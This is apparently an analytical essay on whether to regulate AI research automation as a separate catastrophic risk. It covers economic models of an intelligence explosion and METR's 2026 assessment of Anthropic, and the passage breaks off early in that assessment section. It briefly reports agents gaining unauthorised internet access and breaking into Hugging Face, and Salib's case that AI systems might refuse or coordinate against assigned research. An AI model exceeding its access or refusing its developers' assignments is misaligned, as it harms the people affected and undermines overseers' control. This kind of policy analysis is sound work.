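# Objections to regulating AI research automation as a separate risk

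## What AI research automation is, and the four objections to regulating it separately

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now rely on it daily. Some lawmakers and researchers fear that it could start a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. They want the law to treat it as a separate catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Critics raise four objections: the danger is speculative, a rule would also cover ordinary tools and research, warnings about the danger serve as advertising for the companies that issue them, and oversight of internal research intrudes on science and trade secrets.

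### How developers build a frontier model

To build a frontier model, developers first collect text, code and images, filter out poor material, and generate synthetic examples where natural data is scarce. A training run then adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. This can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In shorter rounds of training that follow, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Developers evaluate the model along the way to find out what it can do and whether it is safe to use. Researchers also run experiments at every stage. Trying each new idea at full scale would be too expensive, so they test a change on a small model and estimate whether the gain will carry over to a large one.

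Research scientists and research engineers do most of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, distinguishes their roles. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets and simulated environments.

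AI systems took on the engineering first. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. Language models also do grading that people used to do. Developers have them judge the output of other models, at very large scale, when filtering training data or conducting safety training.

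The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this multiple almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also reports that Claude can match skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

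In September 2026 Anthropic added a second figure, the share of its research that Claude "leads." *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular statistics on how much of the company's research AI performs. It reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. No measured area of the work had reached AL5.

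The reliability of the 26% figure depends on how Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced it. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work and the lack of any standard method, as Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the models improve. The main outside evidence on speed is a November 2026 assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

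### The feedback loop

The fear attached to these figures is much older than the figures. Good (1966), a statistician, stated it in an essay usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but later quotations often omit his condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

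Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds every human, but the present version doesn't require one. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems act as extra staff as they improve at research, and the larger staff then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. If AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of people.

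The loop could run quickly because much of the gain would come from software. A developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Several factors limit how much automation can speed up AI research. Discoveries get harder as researchers exhaust the easy ones. Economists try to estimate the returns to research effort, which determine whether more AI labour would outpace this effect. Experiments need computing power and data, and training runs take time even when labour is plentiful. Some tasks may also resist automation for a long time. Anthropic has already encountered a small example of such a limit, when Claude began producing more code and human review of it became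 the bottleneck.

Toner and colleagues describe two separate dangers if the loop does run. First, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, leaving people less time to notice and respond to them. Second, people would understand and control less of the research, because AI systems would be doing it and producing work that humans find hard to follow. An AI system with unwanted goals might then influence the design of its successors.

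### Weak and strong recursion

Much confusion in the debate comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build better ones. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that leading companies define the phrase differently. Some count any contribution from AI to the next model, while others reserve the phrase for AI that builds the next model fully autonomously.

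Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, proposed distinguishing weak recursion from strong recursion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, which he writes in a personal capacity. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railway. Ball regards this as the normal course of technological history, and AI has been an input to better AI for years. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as anyone knows, that has never happened, and Ball sees almost no evidence of it in the companies' published figures or in METR's study.

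John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a similar point in the Associated Press article. He says researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

The distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful, but it settles less than it first seems to. Ball wants humans to keep practical control over AI development, and he supports laws to enforce that. He also concedes that weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster than anything seen so far, within about a year, and increase the risks in cryptography, chemistry and biomedicine. The danger of losing time can therefore arise while humans still set every goal. The danger of losing control over the research belongs mostly to strong recursion and the stages leading up to it. Anthropic's scale has two levels between an assistant and full autonomy, AI that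 collaborates and AI that leads, so a legislator would have to decide where the law begins to apply.

### What a separate category would be

A separate category is a legal or policy class that treats AI research automation as a catastrophic risk in itself, apart from any weapons or attacks it might also bring closer. The requirements it imposes could be light or heavy.

The lightest version requires reporting. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies tell governments and third-party auditors what fraction of research contributions AI systems produce, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, how the company decides to widen internal use of a model, and what incidents occur. Most of this information stays inside the companies unless they choose to publish it. An audit rule goes further by having outsiders check, either by testing a system before the company uses it internally or by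 working inside the company as embedded evaluators, much as resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants.

A threshold imposes duties once automation or speed reaches a measured level. Anthropic's safety policy contains one, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company counts its progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause. A law could require extra safeguards once a company meets such a test, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period. A licence would require a company to get permission before it started automating AI research. A ban would forbid the practice, and two bills in the US Congress would move in that direction.

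The alternative is to regulate results, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. A rule aimed at this result would require developers to test how well every powerful model can find and exploit such flaws. If a model passed a set level, its developer would have to, for example, tightly limit access to it and protect it strongly against theft. The rule would apply whether people or AI systems had written the training code.

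Such a rule is easier to define, and it addresses a harm that people already recognise. It would have to cover models used internally as well as released ones. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on an internal cyber evaluation gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The results approach depends on defences keeping up. Chan and colleagues think this might happen in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and repair. They are less hopeful about biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but somebody still has to manufacture the vaccines and give them to people one by one. A results rule also does little to keep people from losing their understanding of the research, since that loss may not show up in tests for dangerous skills.

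### The four objections

The simplest objection is that the risk is speculative. "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't," a sceptic named Giansiracusa told Scientific American, adding that he saw no real cause for concern. This doubt has some support, since the experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works.

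Some of the sceptics' older evidence is now out of date, however. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer, for *When AI starts writing itself*, that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. He also argued that automated research would not drive enormous progress without more computing power. That argument does not depend on his claim about software engineering, and it is still unresolved.

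The lack of proof for the explosion justifies rejecting a rule only if the explosion is so unlikely, or the rule so burdensome, that waiting is the better choice, or if convincing evidence would arrive early enough for lawmakers to act on it. Workshop participants who disagreed about how likely such scenarios are still broadly agreed that they are possible and warrant preparation.

Ball's main complaint is overbreadth. He fears policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI", a long-standing practice in the field. Toner and colleagues, for example, define AI research automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. That definition suits a workshop report but would be alarming in a criminal statute. It includes a student's coding assistant and a language model that grades test answers. It also includes much safety work, since frontier developers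 use AI to monitor their agents and to study how models work. The objection defeats a rule if no drafter can separate these uses from the dangerous ones without imposing too great a burden. Proponents reply that a rule can target companies instead of techniques. Chan and colleagues would reserve the stronger reporting and audit duties for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold.

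A third group of critics sees the companies' warnings as marketing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train", and Scientific American notes that sceptics can read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. Claiming that a product can nearly build its own successor makes the product sound impressive, but the claim may still be true. To make a case against a rule, the critics would need to show that the argument for it depends on the companies' own statements, or that the rule would benefit the companies it is meant to restrain, perhaps by imposing costs that newcomers cannot bear. There is some independent evidence, but it is thin. Toner and colleagues concluded from private conversations that heavy use of AI inside the companies was real and "not merely marketing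 hype", though some of those conversations were presumably with company staff.

The last objection is that regulation would be intrusive, both commercially and scientifically. The commercial concern arose when METR studied Anthropic. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked giving rivals a roadmap for going faster, which would make the danger worse.

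The scientific half is about the freedom to ask questions. Rules on which experiments researchers may run would restrict inquiry before anyone has come to harm, and they could reach universities as well as companies. They would also give officials a power they could misuse. Chan and colleagues, who favour regulation, acknowledge that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

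The commercial half of the objection would justify rejecting a rule only if oversight were impossible without exposing companies' secrets. Anthropic's conduct suggests that such oversight is possible, since it gave METR internal data that it kept from the public, and McCandlish supports embedded evaluators. The scientific half would justify rejecting a rule that bans lines of research if a rule on conduct, such as how a company secures and monitors its agents, would give the same protection.

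The people who make these objections have different outlooks. Ball, a technology optimist, rejects a ban because he expects AI-assisted research to bring large gains in medicine and materials, but he accepts embedded evaluators, incident disclosure and audits. Others with a stake in rapid progress want less government involvement. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

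Riedl and Giansiracusa take the opposite view, doubting that the technology will do what its makers claim. Their position is in tension with the optimists' warning that a ban would forfeit great benefits, because that warning assumes the acceleration is real. A sceptic who denies the acceleration has less reason to think a ban would forfeit much.

Civil libertarians can remain neutral on that question because their concern is the state's power to license or inspect research, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. Open-source developers, who publish models or code for anyone to use and modify, worry about compliance because they often have no staff for it and cannot supervise what strangers do with their work. A reporting duty confined to the largest companies would mostly not affect them, but a ban on using AI to improve AI could apply to a volunteer who uses one model to help tune a public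 one.

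## Economic models of an intelligence explosion

The argument that AI progress could run away is an application of the standard equation economists use to relate research effort to progress. The objection that this danger is speculative is therefore partly a dispute about measurable quantities. The central question is whether better AI systems would add research labour faster than new discoveries become harder to make.

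### The growth formula

Let S stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Let R stand for all the research effort that has gone into that software so far. Economists assume that software improves by a steady proportion as effort accumulates:

S = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. If r is 1, doubling all the effort ever spent doubles the level of the software. If r is 2, the same doubling quadruples it.

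Now suppose AI systems take over all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is ten times as efficient lets the developer run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the effort added each month is proportional to S.

The pace of progress is the percentage by which software improves each month. Because S = R^r, that percentage is r times the percentage growth in cumulative effort. Cumulative effort grows each month by the new effort divided by the total, which is proportional to S/R. Since R = S^(1/r), the ratio S/R equals S^(1 − 1/r), and so:

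pace is proportional to S^((r−1)/r)

The sign of r − 1 decides what happens next. The table sets the pace at 1 on the day of full automation.

| r | Pace after software has improved tenfold | Time each doubling of software takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 19% longer |
| 1.0 | 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 3 | 28% shorter |

AI systems improve their successors in every row. At r = 0.8, software improves more and more slowly because the extra AI researchers cannot keep up with the rising difficulty. At r = 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays steady. Above 1, each improvement shortens the wait for the next.

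An r above 1 is not enough to produce a noticeable explosion. For progress to run at ten times its starting pace, software would have to improve about 130-fold if r is 1.9, but a millionfold if r is 1.2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by METR researchers and university economists, reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Reaching a tenfold pace would therefore take less than this 700-fold improvement if r is 1.9, but more than a thousand times as much if r is 1.2, and r would have to stay above 1 throughout. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

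### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues published their article in September 2026, and its 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their case rests on a range of 1.2 to 1.9, which they took from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for the research group Epoch AI.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and software progress by the average rate at which the field's software had become more efficient. The central estimates were all above 1, and the highest was for language models. The 90% intervals were wide, running from about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields included 1, and one of them went down to 0.38.

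They also measured research effort another way, using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power between 2022 and 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as they estimated, effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency. That puts r just under the threshold of 1, whereas their other measure put it above.

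Both measures are poor because they omit relevant research. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came from computer vision. Counting one company's staff and chips misses the academic research the company uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academia would raise r, because academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some software improvements help only in very large training runs. Estimates from that period may therefore overstate software's contribution by including gains that came from more chips.

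The estimates of r also don't measure quite what the formula needs. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a model, but the estimates use how efficiently it can train one. More efficient training gives the company a more capable model, not more copies of it. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in headcount, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could understate the value of capability, since a company might not be able to replace one exceptional researcher with any number of mediocre ones.

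Their best-known projection is that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation splits r into λ/β, where λ describes how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The pace then grows as S^(λ−β), or S^0.39, which matches the simpler formula above only when λ equals 1. Each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before it. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and nine doublings take about 17 months.

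A λ of 1.40 is surprising. It means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of discovery by about 2.6, yet Chan and colleagues say elsewhere that additional researchers bring diminishing returns, because they duplicate one another's work or cannot divide up a problem. If λ is 1 and r stays at their average of about 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace takes just under two years. It takes about three years if r is 1.2 and about 14 months if r is 1.9. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding the equivalent of millions of researchers, so the tenfold pace might arrive sooner.

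The formula may also break down at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies whose inputs and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make unlimited progress at once. In reality, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The formula is therefore a more reliable guide to whether progress would accelerate than to how fast.

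### Whether computing power would stop the loop

The 1.5-year projection assumes that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, compute and data, hard-to-automate tasks, and slow processes. r is supposed to capture only diminishing returns. Compute is the most disputed of the other three, since better software does not add chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

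Ho and Whitfill calculated what happens to r if compute stays fixed. In a competitive market, the share of research money that a company spends on chips roughly indicates how much its results depend on them. They put that share at about two-thirds. Under Cobb–Douglas, the simplest production formula economists use, extra AI labour then has only a third of its full effect. Dividing every estimate of r by three turns 1.2–1.9 into about 0.4–0.6, so the loop fades. Only the very top of the interval for language models, 3.2, would stay above 1, and only barely.

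This is the best evidence for the sceptics, and it comes from the same work that supplies the other side's numbers. Its weakness is that it uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which builds in an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. The threefold cut is too large if AI researchers can replace compute more easily than the formula implies, by designing tests that use less of it or by predicting results without running tests, and too small if they can hardly replace it at all.

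A more general formula has a parameter, ρ, for how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, research needs both, so a shortage of chips limits the pace however much labour a company adds. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the case of ρ = −0.2, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. If labour and compute have equal weight, the labour term drops out of the formula as labour grows without limit, leaving a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ), which is 2^5, or 32, at ρ = −0.2 and only 2 at ρ = −1.

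A ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but it may not rule out the harm that worries regulators. At 30 times today's pace, a year of progress would take about 12 days. Critics who dismiss the risk because compute is limited therefore have to show that the ceiling is low, not only that it exists. No one has measured ρ well enough to show that. Epoch itself, in a passage the essay quotes, knew of no good estimate for AI research.

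In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to two versions of the general formula. The result depends on the kind of experiments that research requires. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

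Suppose a useful test of a new idea has to be one-hundredth the size of the largest training run. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run a test of a given size with half the chips. But it also uses the gain to train a model that is effectively twice as large, so the tests must double in size too, and the company can run only as many as before. If small tests remain informative however large the largest training run becomes, each efficiency gain lets the company run more of them, and the feedback loop can continue.

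Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and AI systems might improve these extrapolations, but a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt to measure how well labour replaces compute as inconclusive. The research community is also small. Parker Whitfill is an author of this study, the Epoch estimates and the Cunningham paper, so they are less independent than work by three separate teams.

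Compute will not stay fixed, either. The total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can buy more chips as their products earn more. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback is already happening within individual companies. It is slower than the software loop, but it weakens any argument that depends on a permanent chip shortage.

### Tasks and processes that resist automation

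The formula for r applies only after AI has taken over the whole research process. Before then, the work that AI cannot do limits how much AI can speed up research. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their present speed, research would go ten times faster. If AI did half of it instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

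This model supports a sceptical view as long as the share of work left to humans, such as choosing which questions to study, stays large. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. AI research could then move very quickly with humans still at its centre. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, predicts that adding agents and compute to a problem will produce more repetition and waste, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

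Chan and colleagues reply with a model by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes bottlenecks from hard tasks. The model shows that an intelligence explosion is possible in principle. There are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will hold back the rest, so forecasts of the date differ. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

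Training runs are the main process that more labour cannot speed up. A company can partly avoid them by improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again, and more efficient training produces a given level of ability sooner. No one knows how much these methods can reduce the delay.

Data may also be a limit, but more in some fields than in others. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace beyond 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can learn from whether their own attempts succeed, and machines can also quickly check the results of much AI research. Biology depends more on slow and costly experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities without accelerating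 in most of the work people do for a living.

Such a narrow acceleration would give society more time to adapt, but it would not necessarily be safe. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to benefit tasks whose answers are easy to verify, including coding in general, and finding flaws in software is largely a coding task. A lawmaker worried about cyberattacks would therefore have reason to care about an explosion even if it never reached the wider economy.

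### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, rather than what would happen after full automation. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven explosion.

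The test multiplies three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They measure how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, research effort to better AI, and AI capabilities to better algorithms. If their product is above 1, a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of more than 1%.

The paper sets the response of algorithms to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. It sets the response of capabilities to algorithms at 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models. The response of research effort to better AI is the least certain of the three, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, meaning each additional point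 on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported gains among engineers, the paper estimates that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came into use, which is about 60% of the threshold.

The estimate supports the sceptics' claim that an explosion has not begun, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of software improvement. The threefold figure for algorithmic efficiency covers only pretraining, the main stage of training. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. With another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year, the requirement rises to about 18%.

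Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues did not include this increase because no company publishes how it divides research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Including it would lower the measured return on effort and make the requirement harder to meet, unless algorithms were also improving faster.

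*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the feedback is getting stronger. In surveys, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are self-reported, and the paper considers the upward trend clearer than the size of the gains. In a METR note with the same title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

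A product above 1 would not guarantee lasting acceleration either, since the elasticities can change. AI might greatly speed up one part of model development but not another. Suppose a training method has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, and then the other step limits it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which a loop accelerates for a time and then stalls.

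### Arguments that do not depend on r

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim carries a heavy burden of proof because it requires very fast growth to continue for a long time. He also gives reasons to expect such growth to slow: ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the rest, and physical resources run out. He adds that performance tends to rise much more slowly than the inputs behind it. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly steady gains in playing strength.

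Several of these objections reappear as parameters in the economic models, so arguing for an explosion requires addressing them quantitatively. The objection that performance rises only steadily as inputs multiply is less damaging than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues build the same pattern into their model, where multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds a constant 6.5 points to the capabilities index. Research can still accelerate, and the loop can sustain itself, if each point adds a large enough percentage to research productivity.

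Thorstad's burden of proof is fair for a confident prediction like Good's, but less appropriate for deciding whether to regulate. A temporary spurt could compress several years of AI progress into one, and a lawmaker can worry about that without believing that AI will become vastly more intelligent than people.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the usual argument that a very capable AI system with the wrong goals would threaten humans, and argues that the same threat applies to AI systems. He uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would behave.

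In Salib's main example, a company trains an AI system to make paper clips. The system earns rewards in training by bending metal, so it comes to pursue metal-bending for its own sake. If the system then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is faster and use all the metal for casting, which would defeat the original system's goal. The system also could not copy its goal into the successor, because a goal acquired in training is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that building a safe successor is about as hard for an AI system as for a person.

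The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger in doing so, and making a successor share their goals. Salib expects them to recognise the danger first, because this seems to require only part of the understanding that the other two abilities need. He expects the ability to reliably make a successor share their goals to come last. If so, systems would hold off from improving themselves until they could do this, and AI progress would pause at around human level.

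The argument is ingenious, but it applies to systems that decide for themselves whether to improve. At AI companies today, people make that decision and assign the work to AI, as Anthropic does with the research that Claude leads. Salib's pause would require AI systems to refuse these assignments, and he argues that they could coordinate to do so better than humans can. A developer whose systems refused might avoid an intelligence explosion, but it would have lost control of its own research, which is one of the dangers the proposed rules address.

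Salib does not oppose regulation, but he thinks that lawmakers who focus on self-improvement may neglect more likely dangers, such as AI systems that hack or people who use AI to make biological weapons. If he is right, there is less reason to regulate self-improvement as a separate category and more reason to adopt rules about dangerous capabilities.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Sceptics can reasonably say that a law should wait until somebody has measured these quantities properly. Toner and colleagues doubt that new measurements would settle the argument, because each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other.

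They give an example from each side. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the models only need better software tools. If more tasks are then automated, the sceptic can answer that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and that the hard ones remain. Both replies are sensible, because people can't tell in advance whether a bottleneck doesn't exist or hasn't yet begun to matter.

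Experiments would help with parts of the dispute. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much less they discover with fewer chips. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. But experiments on present-day systems measure research that still depends on people. For that reason, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that such experiments will show diminishing returns, even if a fully automated system would later produce an explosion.

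Measuring the speed of AI progress may not give warning of a self-sustaining loop of improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models each development cycle somewhat as epidemiologists model a generation of infections, with a reproduction number that is above 1 if an improvement grows as it passes to the next cycle and below 1 if it shrinks. The number can rise above 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying more chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore evidence of acceleration, but it cannot by itself show that the loop is self-sustaining.

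One conclusion is that the uncertainty counts against early regulation. If no observation could persuade supporters that the explosion will not happen, a law based on it would have no obvious reason to expire. The models also don't show where lawmakers should set a limit. The data are consistent with r values of both 0.8 and 1.2, but the models predict an explosion only at the higher value. If the lower value is correct, a ban justified by the higher one would give up the benefits of faster research for nothing.

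The uncertainty is at least as strong a reason not to delay regulation. Under the faster estimates, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within little more than a year of full automation, and legislatures often take longer than that to pass a law.

Which consideration is stronger depends on how much harm the rule would do if the explosion never came. Requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending would do little harm, and it would provide figures that every model in this debate lacks. A ban would do a great deal of harm, so its supporters need better evidence than anyone has yet produced that r is above 1 and that compute would not be a bottleneck.

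## METR's 2026 measurement of AI acceleration at Anthropic

The economic models do not settle how much AI is speeding up AI research today, and most figures come from companies that sell AI. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Some readers took this as a sign that runaway progress was close. Others replied that METR had measured too little to justify alarm, or that its finding was quite ordinary.

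### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for its unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts its AI agents spent on them. METR also saw how efficient the company's training methods had become over time, how much computing power went into each kind of training, and which employees had produced particular gains. It received internal surveys, counts of code, figures for spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about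 15 key employees, but the most sensitive topics were off limits. Anthropic also withheld information in a few cases.

Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did analysis and commented on the work. METR considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, but METR relied on Anthropic for every internal number.

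METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's text, published in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment. Anyone who accepts the headline figure is therefore relying heavily on METR's judgement.

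### Comparing growth before and after October 2025

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index lets researchers compare models released years apart, even after the newest models have mastered the older tests.

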